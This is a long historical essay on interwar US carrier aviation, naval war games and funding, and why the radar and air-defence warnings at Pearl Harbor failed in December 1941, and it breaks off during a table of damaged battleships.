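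Rear Admiral William Moffett, chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, argued for years with the Bureau of Navigation, which decided where officers served, over who would select and assign the aviators. Flying was a poor career for an ambitious officer as long as the best commands went to men from battleships. In June 1926, on the advice of the Morrow Board, Congress required the commander of any carrier or seaplane tender to be a qualified aviator or aviation observer. The same law set a goal of 1,000 naval aircraft within five years.

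Hardly any pilot in 1926 was senior enough to command a ship the size of the *Lexington*, so middle-aged captains went to flying school. Ernest King, who would lead the Navy during the Second World War, qualified in 1927 at the age of 48, and William Halsey in 1935 at 52. Some of the men who had been flying since before the First World War resented these latecomers. But the captains had seniority and friends in the rest of the fleet, and younger officers could now see that a flier might become an admiral. Rosen, who looks for the causes of innovation inside the services, thinks such new paths to promotion matter a great deal.

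Moffett also made expensive mistakes. He believed in rigid airships as scouts for the fleet, and he died in April 1933 when one of them, the *Akron*, crashed off New Jersey, killing 73 people.

### War games and the first carriers

The Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, began thinking about carriers before the United States had one. According to *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021), which draws on College records, the College's president, Rear Admiral William Sims, asked naval intelligence in January 1921 for the latest on British experiments with torpedo bombers and received a secret British history of the subject. The College used such material to keep the fleet data in its war games up to date.

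That February, five months before the *Ostfriesland* sank, Sims told the House Naval Affairs Committee that the Navy should convert six battleships under construction into carriers. He thought a fleet's destroyers could probably block enemy destroyers, but that nothing would stop torpedo aircraft, especially if they attacked from both sides at once. He could imagine a future in which "the airplane carrier becomes a capital ship more powerful than the battleship".

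Horwood and Price call the Navy of these years an exemplary learning organisation. They contrast it with the RAF's staff college, which taught a fixed doctrine and took little interest in whether aircraft could carry it out. They are arguing against the old caricature of the battleship admiral, and they may overcorrect. Sims was an enthusiast and not a typical admiral, but his testimony is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Navy refused to think about aircraft.

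In the College's games, officers moved model ships across a marked floor while umpires worked out the damage from tables. The players learned that a carrier fights differently from a battleship. A battleship does damage steadily for as long as it has shells and targets, while a carrier's aircraft attack together for a few minutes and then have to return to refuel and rearm. The outcome depends on how many aircraft a carrier can launch at once and whether it launches them before the enemy's aircraft arrive, since a few bombs on its flight deck can put it out of the battle.

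Joseph Reeves, a battleship officer who had studied and then taught at Newport, took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft in 1925. The Navy's only carrier was the *Langley*, a slow converted coal ship, and its crew operated about a dozen aircraft. They took each aircraft below after it landed, before the next could come in. Reeves had them park it at the front of the deck, behind a barrier, so the next pilot could land almost immediately. The *Langley* soon operated more than forty aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, some of the more experienced aviators thought Reeves's methods dangerous, but those methods became the basis of all American carrier operations.

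The Navy added these carriers before the attack on Pearl Harbor:

| Carrier | Entered service | Approximate tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* | 1927 | 33,000 |
| *Saratoga* | 1927 | 33,000 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 |
| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 20,000 |
| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 20,000 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 |
| *Hornet* | 1941 | 20,000 |

The *Langley* became a seaplane tender in 1936 and is not one of the seven. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* used nearly half of the 135,000 tons that the Washington treaty allowed for carriers. The Navy made the *Ranger* small so that it could fit more carriers into the remaining tonnage, a decision it later regretted. It paid for the *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* from a 1933 public works fund meant to create jobs. The *Wasp* was small because under 15,000 tons were left. By 1936, when work on the *Wasp* began, the Navy had built or started as many carriers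 as the treaty permitted. It had been slow to reach that limit, but the lack of a seventh carrier before then can't be blamed on contempt for carriers.

### The strike on the Panama Canal, January 1929

From 1923 to 1940 the Navy tested its ideas in the Fleet Problems, large exercises in which two sides manoeuvred freely against each other and umpires ruled on the results. Fleet Problem IX was the first to include the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A Black force under Admiral William Pratt, which included the *Saratoga*, had to disable the Panama Canal. A Blue force had to defend the canal with the *Lexington*, patrol seaplanes, and the Army and Navy aircraft stationed in the Canal Zone.

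Black started from Magdalena Bay in Mexico, 2,750 nautical miles from Panama. Pratt planned to take battleships, destroyers and the *Saratoga* south towards the Galápagos Islands and then turn north for the canal. The Navy's budget did not cover enough fuel to send all the destroyers by that route. Reeves, by now a rear admiral, suggested that the *Saratoga* go with a single cruiser and make a fast final run overnight, and Pratt agreed.

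On 25 January, while Blue's *Lexington* was launching a strike based on a mistaken report, Black's battleships came out of a squall about 15 miles away and opened fire. The *Lexington* should have been ruled sunk, but the umpires ruled her heavily damaged to keep her in the exercise. That evening Black's *Saratoga* met the Blue cruiser *Detroit* and sank it with her own guns. The *Saratoga*'s escort was running out of fuel, so the *Detroit* changed sides to replace it. It then broke the rules by continuing to report the *Saratoga*'s position to Blue.

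The reports helped Blue little because the damaged *Lexington* could not get close enough to find the *Saratoga*. The *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft at 5:48 the next morning, 140 miles from the canal. They reached the Miraflores and Gatun locks at about seven and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled both sets of locks destroyed and the canal unusable. Blue shot down none of the attackers, although several ran short of fuel and had to land and surrender.

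Then Blue's battleships found the *Saratoga* in fog at fairly close range, and the umpires ruled her sunk. A submarine sank her again soon afterward. She too was allowed to continue, and later in the exercise the two large carriers fought a gun duel at a range of about nine miles.

Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried about how often the carriers had been in great danger. Pratt thought that destroying the canal was worth the loss of a carrier. Both men had evidence for their views. Aircraft in 1929 had such short range that a carrier had to come close enough to its target that it might not escape. Pratt became Chief of Naval Operations in 1930, so it is hard to argue that the battleship admirals suppressed his view.

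### The mock raid on Pearl Harbor, February 1932

People most often cite the exercise of Sunday 7 February 1932 as the ignored warning. In the scenario, an enemy, Black, had captured Oahu and held it with about 18,000 troops, about fifteen submarines and a force of land-based aircraft, and Blue had to retake it. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell went ahead of the Blue fleet with the *Saratoga*, the *Lexington* and seven destroyers to weaken Black's air force before the landings. His account is in the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932).

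The carriers left California just after midnight on 1 February. On the last night they fixed their position from two lighthouses on the islands, then turned and ran north of Oahu. Starting at about 5:40 a.m., they launched 150 aircraft 40 miles off the island's northern tip, in squalls, a 35-knot wind and a rough sea. The pilots attacked the Army's Wheeler Field and its Luke Field, which was on Ford Island in the middle of Pearl Harbor. They also attacked Schofield Barracks and some smaller airfields. They met little opposition, and all of them got back.

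Yarnell's squadron-by-squadron account of the raid lists no ships among the targets, although American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026) includes "ships in the anchorage." His targets were Black's aircraft and troops, so the raid rehearsed only part of what Japan did in 1941. Parts of the raid also went badly. Several squadrons machine-gunned dummy aircraft on Luke Field, and one dropped 45 bombs on an ammunition depot that Black had already emptied.

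The umpires were much harder on the attackers than on the island. By the next morning they had ruled that Yarnell had lost 26 aircraft, and that a submarine had got within 2,500 yards of the *Saratoga* and done her 19 per cent damage. The high wind had helped the submarine get close, because the carriers had to slow to six to ten knots to operate their aircraft. On 10 February, during Yarnell's third raid, fifteen Black bombers reached the carriers. The umpires ruled that a 2,000-pound bomb had hit the *Saratoga* and put her flight deck out of action. That evening they told Yarnell he had 52 aircraft left of the 171, including spares, that he had sailed with. After the landings on 12 February he had 23.

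Yarnell disputed the rulings, writing that umpires had to decide quickly and with poor information, under rules that could "react in artificial, misleading, or unforeseen ways". He thought that in a real war Blue would have had undisputed control of the air before the main landing. He was defending his own performance, but some of his objections were fair, since umpires in a peacetime exercise have to estimate what bombs would have done to a hangar even when aircraft clearly reached it.

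According to American Heritage, the umpires concluded that it was "doubtful if air attacks can be launched against Oahu" in the face of strong air defences without endangering the carriers and losing many aircraft. Yarnell's own conclusions were close to theirs, although the magazine treats the verdict as the battleship admirals overruling him. He wrote that an enemy would most likely base aircraft on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range, which is close to the plan Mitchell had imagined in 1924. He doubted that any nation would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences when it had other means. This was a sensible guess in 1932, because Japan then had only three carriers, half the number it sent to attack Oahu in 1941.

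Yarnell did want more carriers. He complained of a "serious lack" of them and recommended holding some back from any raid so that the fleet would still have aircraft for the landing.

The raid was part of Grand Joint Exercise No. 4, although historians disagree on this. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, puts it in Fleet Problem XIII and credits the *Lexington* alone. An Army War College article (2024) treats the two exercises as simultaneous. Yarnell named the joint exercise in the title of his report. The Chief of Naval Operations had announced it in May 1931, in the U.S. Navy's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931), as a problem drawn up by the Joint Board and approved by both service departments. Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4*, a press report from just before the raid, used the same name. An archive entry lists the two exercises separately,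 and Fleet Problem XIII followed in March.

The US Naval War College's *Memorandum, Umpire reports* (1932), dated 16 January, shows that the Navy was keeping the two apart even before the raid.

### What the Navy thought carriers were for

The Navy had bought carriers and trained people to use them, but its doctrine changed more slowly. Jones argues that most officers still expected a war at sea to be decided by one great battle between lines of battleships. They saw carriers as useful for scouting, raiding and protecting the fleet from the air, but too fragile for the main fight. Official reports on the exercises focused on what had gone wrong and contained little about what the successes might mean for strategy.

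For the Fleet Problem exercise of March 1930, in the Caribbean, planners defined a carrier with its cruisers and destroyers as a complete unit, a "high-speed striking force", according to Naval Aviation News. But by 1939, an Army airman who had flown with the fleet found the carriers stationed close behind its centre, normally between 1,000 yards and five miles behind the ship on which the fleet kept station (Office of the Chief of the Air Corps, *Report on Fleet Problem XX*, 1939). On the day of the main battle, one side's carriers spent much of their time between the divisions of battleships so that the battleships' anti-aircraft guns could protect them, though this put them under stray shellfire.

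He doubted that the guns would be enough. A carrier has to steam into the wind to launch and land aircraft, so if the fleet was heading the other way, the carriers left its protection. He had seen them finish a day's flying about 50 miles away. There was usually no warning of an approaching attack, and he had often watched bombers and torpedo aircraft complete their runs before any gun opened fire. He reported that most naval opinion held that the bomber had not yet ended the battleship's usefulness.

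The same year, King, one of the keenest aviators among the admirals, issued guidance on carrier operations. According to Jones, who draws on the historian Thomas Hone, King warned against using carriers for sustained strikes and stressed how limited they were while launching and recovering aircraft. King had commanded the *Lexington*, so his caution did not come from ignorance of carriers. Radar would soon give carriers some warning of an attack, but the fleet received its first few sets only in 1940.

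The Navy had therefore adopted carriers but had not completed the larger change that scholars call innovation. It had not settled how several carriers should fight together, and Jones shows that it learned this during the war, with heavy losses.

### Britain and Japan

Britain led the world in carriers in 1918, and the US Navy studied its experiments closely. But the RAF took over the Royal Navy's aircraft that year, and the Admiralty did not regain full control of them until 1939. This horrified American naval officers. In material prepared for editors and clubs in 1925, US naval intelligence called the British position "deplorable" because a carrier's captain had no authority over the fliers on board. The material was propaganda against Mitchell, but Horwood and Price think the Navy drew the right lesson. Britain went to war in 1939 with good ships but too few modern aircraft to put on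 them.

Japan, like the United States, used the treaty to turn large warships under construction into carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Japan also designed auxiliary ships that its yards could later convert into carriers, according to Defense Media Network's *Centennial of Naval Aviation Carriers at War*. In April 1941 it put its main carriers under one command, which the US Navy had not done. Jones judges that Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, although it trained too few pilots to replace heavy losses.

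Even Japan was still building battleships, including the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, the largest ever made, while it assembled the carrier force that attacked Pearl Harbor. The American, British and Japanese navies all kept both battleships and carriers, and no enemy had used carriers against any of them when they made these choices. American caution about carriers in the 1930s was therefore fairly normal. The US Navy was ahead of the British and behind the Japanese in adopting carriers.

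### The money, 1934–1940

The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 kept total carrier tonnage at the treaty limit of 135,000 tons. In January 1938, with Japan at war in China, Roosevelt told Congress that American defences were inadequate, and in May Congress raised the carrier limit to 175,000 tons. His request for the Army that year included money for anti-aircraft equipment but none for aircraft, according to *The Air Corps Prepares for War, 1939-41*, a chapter of the Army's official air history.

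A year later, aircraft took more than half of what Roosevelt asked for. The Munich crisis had come in between, and Britain and France had given way to Hitler partly because they feared his bombers. In January 1939 Roosevelt called the Air Corps' 1,700 aircraft "utterly inadequate" and asked for a $300 million programme, after the War Department had talked him out of a larger one. Within three months Congress had approved the purchase of 3,251 aircraft, for a total strength of 5,500. The money was half of what the Air Corps had received in the previous fourteen years combined. The threat of an attack was enough to make the President and Congress act. German bombers had by then attacked towns in Spain, including Guernica in 1937, but not Britain, France or the United States.

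The Air Corps' plans then went out of date faster than it could carry them out:

| Date | Goal |
|---|---|
| Spring 1939 | 24 combat groups |
| May 1940 | 41 groups |
| Summer 1940 | 54 groups |
| Autumn 1941 | 84 groups |

On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked in the west, Roosevelt called for factories to produce 50,000 military aircraft a year and for the Army and Navy to have 50,000 between them. American industry was used to making about 2,000 a year. It delivered 3,770 in the second half of 1940 and 19,428 in 1941, but many of these went to Britain. By 7 December 1941 the Army had formed seventy groups, fourteen of them for heavy bombers. Many had only a core of staff, and few had suitable aircraft.

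*The Air Corps Prepares for War, 1939-41* describes time as the one thing Congress could not provide. All the aircraft the Army fought with in the first two years of the war were in production before Pearl Harbor, at least in small numbers. The B-29, which later bombed Japan, dated from a 1940 design. Congress was no longer the obstacle, but the Air Corps had only partly adopted air power because it had received so little of what it had bought.

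The Navy's largest increases came in the summer of 1940. The *Naval Expansion Act, 14 June 1940* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1940) added 79,500 tons of carriers and raised the limit on naval aircraft to 4,500. The *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1940) added another 200,000 tons of carriers and raised the aircraft limit to 15,000, which the Navy could exceed with the President's approval.

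Carl Vinson, the Georgia congressman who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, steered both through the House. During the debate in June, he reportedly said that "the backbone of the Navy today is the aircraft carrier". The quotation appears in *The Georgia Swamp Fox that Fathered the Two Ocean Navy* (2014), a blog post by theleansubmariner written more than seventy years later, so the exact wording is uncertain. In the same passage, Vinson adds that he was no less committed to battleships, a remark that people who quote him tend to leave out.

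The July law fits the fuller version. It provided 385,000 tons of battleships, nearly twice the tonnage for carriers. But the same sentence of the law let the Navy move up to 30 per cent of the whole increase, or 397,500 tons, between types of ship. This was more than the entire battleship allowance, so the Navy was free to build carriers instead.

### When could a carrier ordered after Pearl Harbor have fought?

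The *Essex* class were the standard American fleet carriers of the war. Each displaced about 27,100 tons, so the limits set by Congress convert into ships like this:

| Law | Carrier tonnage added | New total | Addition in *Essex*-class ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | – | 135,000 | – |
| May 1938 | 40,000 | 175,000 | 1.5 |
| 14 June 1940 | 79,500 | 254,500 | 2.9 |
| 19 July 1940 | 200,000 | 454,500 | 7.4 |

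The three increases add up to 319,500 tons. The *Hornet* used about 20,000, which left about 299,500, enough for eleven *Essex*-class ships. The Navy ordered eleven, three in July 1940 and eight that September. Shipyards had started five of them by the day of the attack.

The dates of the *Essex* herself give the lead time. The last column starts the same clock on 8 December 1941.

| Stage | USS *Essex* | Months from order | If ordered on 8 December 1941 |
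|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 3 July 1940 | 0 | 8 December 1941 |
| Construction begins | 28 April 1941 | 10 | October 1942 |
| Launch | 31 July 1942 | 25 | January 1944 |
| Entry into service | 31 December 1942 | 30 | June 1944 |
| First combat, off Marcus Island | 31 August 1943 | 38 | February 1945 |

The Navy ordered the carrier *Bennington*, for example, on 15 December 1941, and she first went into action in February 1945, six months before Japan surrendered. Some of the delay came from waiting for a free slipway. If a yard had started work on the day of the order and the ship had taken as long as the *Essex* to go from the start of construction to first combat, she would have fought in about April 1944. That would still have been too late for the carrier battles of 1942, and the American offensive across the central Pacific was already well under way.

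The Navy could get a carrier faster by converting another ship. In January 1942 it ordered a yard to finish a cruiser as the light carrier *Independence*, which entered service a year later. But the yard had started building the cruiser in May 1941, so this carrier too depended on a hull begun before the attack.

### Did the fall of France do what Pearl Harbor usually gets credit for?

Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, asked Congress for $4 billion of new ships on 17 June 1940, three days after German troops entered Paris. According to theleansubmariner, the House approved the expansion the next day by 316 votes to none, after less than an hour of debate. Two years earlier, opponents had demanded evidence that the country was exposed to attack. A German victory in Europe persuaded them, without any attack on American territory.

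This gives some support to the idea that legislatures pay for weapons when an attack frightens them, even an attack on another country. Germany's use of aircraft was also a direct argument for air power. The Air Corps sent observers to France and England and changed its designs after they reported back.

France's defeat did less to change what kind of navy Congress wanted. In January, when the western front was quiet, the Navy had asked for the increase that became law on 14 June. Carriers made up 48 per cent of the tonnage in that law, which included no new battleships. In the law of 19 July, which followed the defeat, carriers made up 15 per cent. The defeat made Congress willing to buy far more ships of every kind, but Congress was already favouring carriers before France fell.

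The extra ships still mattered. The *Hornet* had already used part of the earlier authorization, so without the July law the Navy would have had authority for about four *Essex*-class carriers on the day Japan attacked, instead of eleven.

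## Why did the attack on Pearl Harbor surprise a force that had foreseen it?

Roosevelt kept the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor from May 1940, hoping to deter Japan. The Navy commanded the ships, but the Army had to protect them in harbour with its fighters, anti-aircraft guns and radar. In 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel led the fleet and Lieutenant General Walter Short led the Army in Hawaii. Both services thought Japan might open a war by bombing the base. Eight months before Japan did so, two of the officers responsible for air defence described such an attack quite accurately.

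### The warnings of 1941

On the night of 11 November 1940, twenty-one British biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto, in southern Italy. They put three battleships out of action with torpedoes and lost two aircraft. Mitchell's bombers had sunk an empty ship in 1921, but the ships at Taranto had crews, guns and barrage balloons, whose cables endanger low-flying aircraft.

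Ten weeks later Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the Navy had been reviewing the security of Pearl Harbor, partly because of reports from abroad of successful air attacks on ships in their bases (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). He thought it "easily possible" that Japan would begin a war with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base. He ranked six dangers, with bombing first and torpedo aircraft second. He considered the defences against the other four (sabotage, submarines, mines and gunfire) satisfactory. He expected two to twelve squadrons to attack from carriers.

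The Army had 36 fighters on Oahu to meet an air attack. Its lookouts relied on their eyes and on devices that could pick up the sound of an aircraft up to four miles away. Knox asked Stimson to give top priority to fighters, anti-aircraft guns and a warning network in Hawaii. He also wanted joint plans, agreed levels of readiness and a weekly air-raid exercise.

Stimson replied within two weeks and agreed completely. In the War Department's *Air Defense of Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* (1941), he promised 31 more fighters almost at once and 50 modern ones in March. The Army had only three barrage balloons on hand, and Stimson's advisers thought large smoke screens impractical in Hawaii. But the Army had already ordered radar for the islands, and Stimson expected it in June, the earliest delivery he could get.

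Local commanders drew up joint plans that spring. According to the Office of the Commandant's *Air Defense of Pearl Harbor*, the Navy's shore command in Hawaii reported that the plans were in effect and still being improved.

One of the resulting papers, dated 31 March 1941, was by Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Army's aircraft in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Navy's patrol aircraft there. Their forecast, in the Naval Base Defense Air Force and Hawaiian Air Force's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), included these points:

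- Japan had never declared war before starting hostilities.
- A fast Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters with no warning from American intelligence.
- The most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu was from the air, by one or more carriers that would probably come within 300 miles.
- An attack at dawn would probably achieve complete surprise whatever patrols the Americans flew, and their fighters might be slow to take off.

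Japan sent six carriers, which launched their aircraft around dawn from roughly 230 miles north of Oahu. Martin and Bellinger's main mistake was to think that a dawn attack would at least give them all day to find and bomb the carriers. On 7 December the Americans never found them. ibiblio's *Index of Exhibits* lists a letter of 14 April that enclosed the estimate for the War Department, so officials in Washington had it too.

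### Torpedo nets and air patrols

A net hung around a moored ship can stop a torpedo, but Kimmel's battleships had none. In February 1941 Admiral Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, advised him that aircraft needed about 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully. Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep, and the nets then available would have obstructed ships in a crowded harbour. In June the Navy Department warned that torpedoes could now work in shallower water, but it still thought attacks in deeper water more likely, and nobody ordered the nets. The Japanese fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins, which kept them from diving into the mud.

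A net across the harbour entrance was there mainly to keep out submarines. The Roberts Commission, which Roosevelt appointed to investigate the attack, found that the net's crew had opened it at 4:58 that morning for two minesweepers and left it open until 8:40 (reported in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*). A closed net would not have stopped the torpedoes that aircraft dropped inside the harbour.

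Martin and Bellinger wanted to search the sea by air in every direction each day, but they calculated that they could keep this up only "for a very short period". About half their aircraft were fit to fly at any time, and they needed to keep the long-range ones for scouting once a war began. They decided against full patrols unless other intelligence pointed to a raid "within rather narrow time limits". No such intelligence arrived, and on 7 December no American aircraft was searching the waters north of the island. The shortage of aircraft explains why nobody searched the whole circle every day, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving the north uncovered, since the Navy's own carriers had approached from there in the mock raid of 1932.

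Keeping aircraft ready to fly at short notice also tired the crews and cut into training. Martin and Bellinger proposed five degrees of readiness, from four minutes' notice for fighters to four hours for all aircraft. The four-hour level allowed normal training to continue. According to the Roberts Commission's findings, as reported in Time, the Army's aircraft were on four hours' notice when the Japanese attacked.

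### Sunday morning at Opana

Radar detects aircraft by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. The Army's SCR-270 set travelled on trucks and could detect aircraft up to about 130 miles away. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*, the Army had six mobile sets working on Oahu by early December 1941. It had moved one to Opana, near the island's northern tip, at Thanksgiving.

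The operators telephoned their readings to an information centre at Fort Shafter, near Honolulu, where plotters marked the position of each aircraft on a large board. A controller was then supposed to work out which aircraft were hostile and direct fighters to them.

Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were at Opana on 7 December. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot, was the only officer at the information centre. The times below come mainly from their accounts in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr* and the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*. These accounts sometimes differ by a few minutes.

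| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | Lockard and Elliott start the set, and Tyler starts his shift. |
| 7:00 | The scheduled session ends, and the plotters go to breakfast. The truck due to collect Lockard and Elliott has not come, so they keep the set on for practice. |
| 7:02 | An echo appears 136 miles away, almost due north. It is so large that Lockard suspects a fault in the set. |
| About 7:10 | Elliott telephones Fort Shafter. Nobody answers the direct line, so he tries another and reaches the switchboard operator, who thinks everyone has left. |
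| 7:15–7:20 | The operator finds Tyler, who speaks to Lockard and tells him not to worry about it. |
| About 7:40 | The echo disappears some 20 miles out, where reflections from the mountains hide it. |
| 7:45 | Lockard and Elliott leave for breakfast. |
| 7:55 | The attack on Pearl Harbor begins. |
| About 8:20 | Major Tindal, a trained controller, reaches the information centre. |

Elliott had to talk Lockard into making the call, because Lockard thought their work had ended at seven. Neither man suspected an attack. They took their log back to camp because they were proud to have detected something so far away.

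Tyler had a reason to expect friendly aircraft. A friend in the bomber force had told him that an Oahu radio station played Hawaiian music nonstop when bombers were flying in from the mainland, so the crews could steer by it. He had heard the music on his drive to work, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*. B-17s were indeed on their way, due to land at 8 a.m. He also thought the echo might be Navy aircraft, since the Navy usually kept its movements secret from the Army.

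In a later interview with the National WWII Museum, Tyler said the Japanese had come in on almost the same course as the B-17s. But he had told the Roberts Commission that he thought the bombers were off course. San Francisco is north-east of Oahu, and Elliott placed the echo only three degrees east of north.

Accounts also differ on what the operators told Tyler. A historian interviewed by the Los Angeles Times (2010) said they never mentioned their estimate of about fifty aircraft. Lockard testified that he had reported an unusually large number, and Tyler's testimony agrees. Tyler therefore knew the group was large but may not have heard a figure, which could have mattered because only twelve B-17s were coming.

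Tyler had done one earlier shift there and had never seen a radar screen. He told the Commission, "I did not know what my duties were." None of the inquiries found him negligent.

### What was missing between the radar and the fighters

If Tyler had recognised the attack, he would have had about 35 minutes to respond. Ships' crews could have used that time to man their guns and close watertight doors. The fighters were on four hours' notice, and the centre had no controller to direct any that got into the air.

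Major Kenneth Bergquist, the operations officer of the fighter force, was trying to fix this. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist* describes his months of frustration. In spring 1941 the Army sent him to a school in New York that taught an air-defence system based on British experience. When he returned, he wrote a report on what Hawaii needed and never saw it again. He then began, without permission, to build a small control centre in a basement at Wheeler Field. When he asked for headsets, headquarters demanded to know what right he had to set up an information centre.

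The Army finished a proper centre near Fort Shafter in November, but much of what made such a system work was still missing:

- **People who could identify aircraft.** The centre needed liaison officers from the Navy and the bomber force, who would know where their own aircraft were. One general's stock answer was that they "couldn't be spared".
- **Authority.** Bergquist wanted the controller to be able to direct the anti-aircraft guns of both services and keep track of every aircraft. Other commanders resisted, and no single commander in Hawaii could overrule both the Army and the Navy.
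- **Control of the radar.** The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, insisted on setting up the stations before handing them over to the airmen. Bergquist thought this cost about a month.
- **Round-the-clock operation.** Bergquist asked for it at a meeting on 24 November, but nothing happened before the attack.

An order of 5 November announced an Interceptor Command to run the whole system. One general on the Army Board thought the order misled the Navy into believing the command already existed.

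Generators also broke down, and the Army had not installed any of the permanent stations. Short complained to Washington about delays in building on park land. General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, replied that National Park Service officials objected to structures that would spoil the view, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*.

Even after the attack had started, the warning system could not supply the most useful fact it had collected, which was the direction the Japanese had come from. Elliott's log showed it, and he gave the log to his platoon commander at about eight o'clock. He said that nobody outside his own camp asked him about it that day. The Roberts Commission found that the system gave no reliable information about the aircraft returning to their carriers.

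The Army had bought radar and trained most of the men who worked the sets, but had not connected the sets to the people who could have acted on the readings. This was a failure by senior officers, which Bergquist blamed on their ignorance of what air defence could do. The attack solved much of the problem. After it, he said, he only had to snap his fingers to get what he wanted. He found the missing staff within a day or two and had the centre working in about a week.

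His testimony is some of the best evidence that an attack can force a military to change. But the change took only a week because the radar sets, the building and most of the trained operators were already there. If the Army had refused to buy radar until December 1941, Hawaii would have waited months for it.

### Too much information, or too little?

The best-known explanation of the surprise comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals before the attack but also many reports pointing elsewhere, and that the right signals were easy to pick out only afterward.

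Much of the evidence from Hawaii fits her account. Even after the attack, Commander Joseph Rochefort, who led the Navy's codebreakers there, told the Roberts Commission that Japan's foreign ministry had always collected "a vast amount of useless information". He included reports of ships entering and leaving Pearl Harbor, according to Station HYPO's *Foot Notes* (2018). Another possible signal was a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a person in Honolulu about daily flights, searchlights and ships (CIA (1946)). At 7:12 on the morning of the attack, the naval base received a report that the destroyer *Ward* had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance, but officers had heard many false reports of submarines and wanted confirmation. Tyler, too, had seen plots of other aircraft around the islands for an hour before Lockard's call.

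However, noise does not fully explain the surprise. Martin and Bellinger had already identified a dawn carrier raid as the most likely danger, and Lockard and Elliott picked out the right radar echo, but the information got lost after that.

Erik Dahl argues almost the reverse of Wohlstetter in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He thinks broad warnings are common and of little use. To prevent an attack, commanders need specific intelligence and must be willing to listen to it. On this view, the commanders in Hawaii had too little specific intelligence, however much other information they had.

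The patrol decision supports him strongly. Martin and Bellinger knew what form an attack would take, but said they could not search properly without knowing roughly when it would come. On 27 November the Navy sent Kimmel a war warning to expect Japanese aggression within days, but the targets it named were in Southeast Asia and the Philippines. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) found that both commanders were relying on Washington to tell them if Hawaii became a target. Washington had decoded messages ordering Japanese agents to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, but did not pass them on. Six months later, before the Battle of Midway, Rochefort's codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would attack, and the fleet was waiting.

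Lockard's report from Opana gave the direction, distance and approximate size of the attacking force. That is about as specific as a warning can be, yet nobody acted on it, so Dahl cannot explain the failure by the quality of the intelligence alone. His other condition for success is that the recipient be ready to listen, and he can argue that Tyler was not.

Richard Betts put more weight on the response in his 1982 book *Surprise Attack*. He argued that leaders usually receive some warning but hesitate to act because an alert is costly and the warning may be wrong. This fits the four hours' notice and the officers who "couldn't be spared". Short also took the November warning mainly as a reason to guard against sabotage, so his men parked aircraft close together, where sentries could protect them more easily. Stimson thought Short had no excuse. In Time's *Pearl Harbor*, he argues that Short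 knew war was threatening and Japan might attack at any moment, and should have used his radar for more than a small part of the day.

Stimson was defending his own department. The Dorn Report also blames officials in Washington for failing to check what Kimmel and Short were doing about the warning. The congressional inquiry of 1945–46 called the mistakes in Hawaii "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine).

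Dahl best explains the missing patrols, and Betts best explains the low readiness. Wohlstetter is most useful for understanding why Tyler and the officers who heard from the *Ward* did not realize what was happening. All three explanations could be true even if no one doubted that aircraft could sink ships or that radar worked.

### Surprise as evidence of neglect

The success of a surprise attack depends heavily on what the defenders happen to be doing at the time. An attacker who chooses the time and place can often surprise a well-equipped force as well as a badly equipped one, so the surprise alone is weak evidence that a force was badly equipped. Neglect of a technology lasts for years and leaves a record in orders, budgets and training.

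The Philippines are an even clearer example than Hawaii. Japanese aircraft caught American B-17s on the ground at Clark Field about ten hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. The commanders there knew the war had started, and they had some of the Army's best bombers and a working radar set that detected the raid.

Surprise and neglect can also occur together. When the British attacked Taranto, the Italian navy had no aircraft carriers and no radar in service. Italy's failure to build or buy them before the raid is the evidence of neglect, and that evidence would be just as strong if the British had never attacked.

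## What did the attack on Pearl Harbor change?

The attack lasted about two hours. Japanese aircraft hit all eight battleships in the harbour, damaged three cruisers and three destroyers, and destroyed 188 American aircraft, most of them on the ground. Japan lost 29 aircraft.

| Battleship | Condition after the attack | Ready for service again |
|---|---|---|
| *Arizona* | Blew up and sank | Never |
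| *Oklahoma* | Capsized | Never |
| *West Virginia* | Sank at her mooring | July 1944 |
| *California* | Sank at her mooring | January 1944 |
| *Nevada* | Run aground by her crew | Late 1942 |
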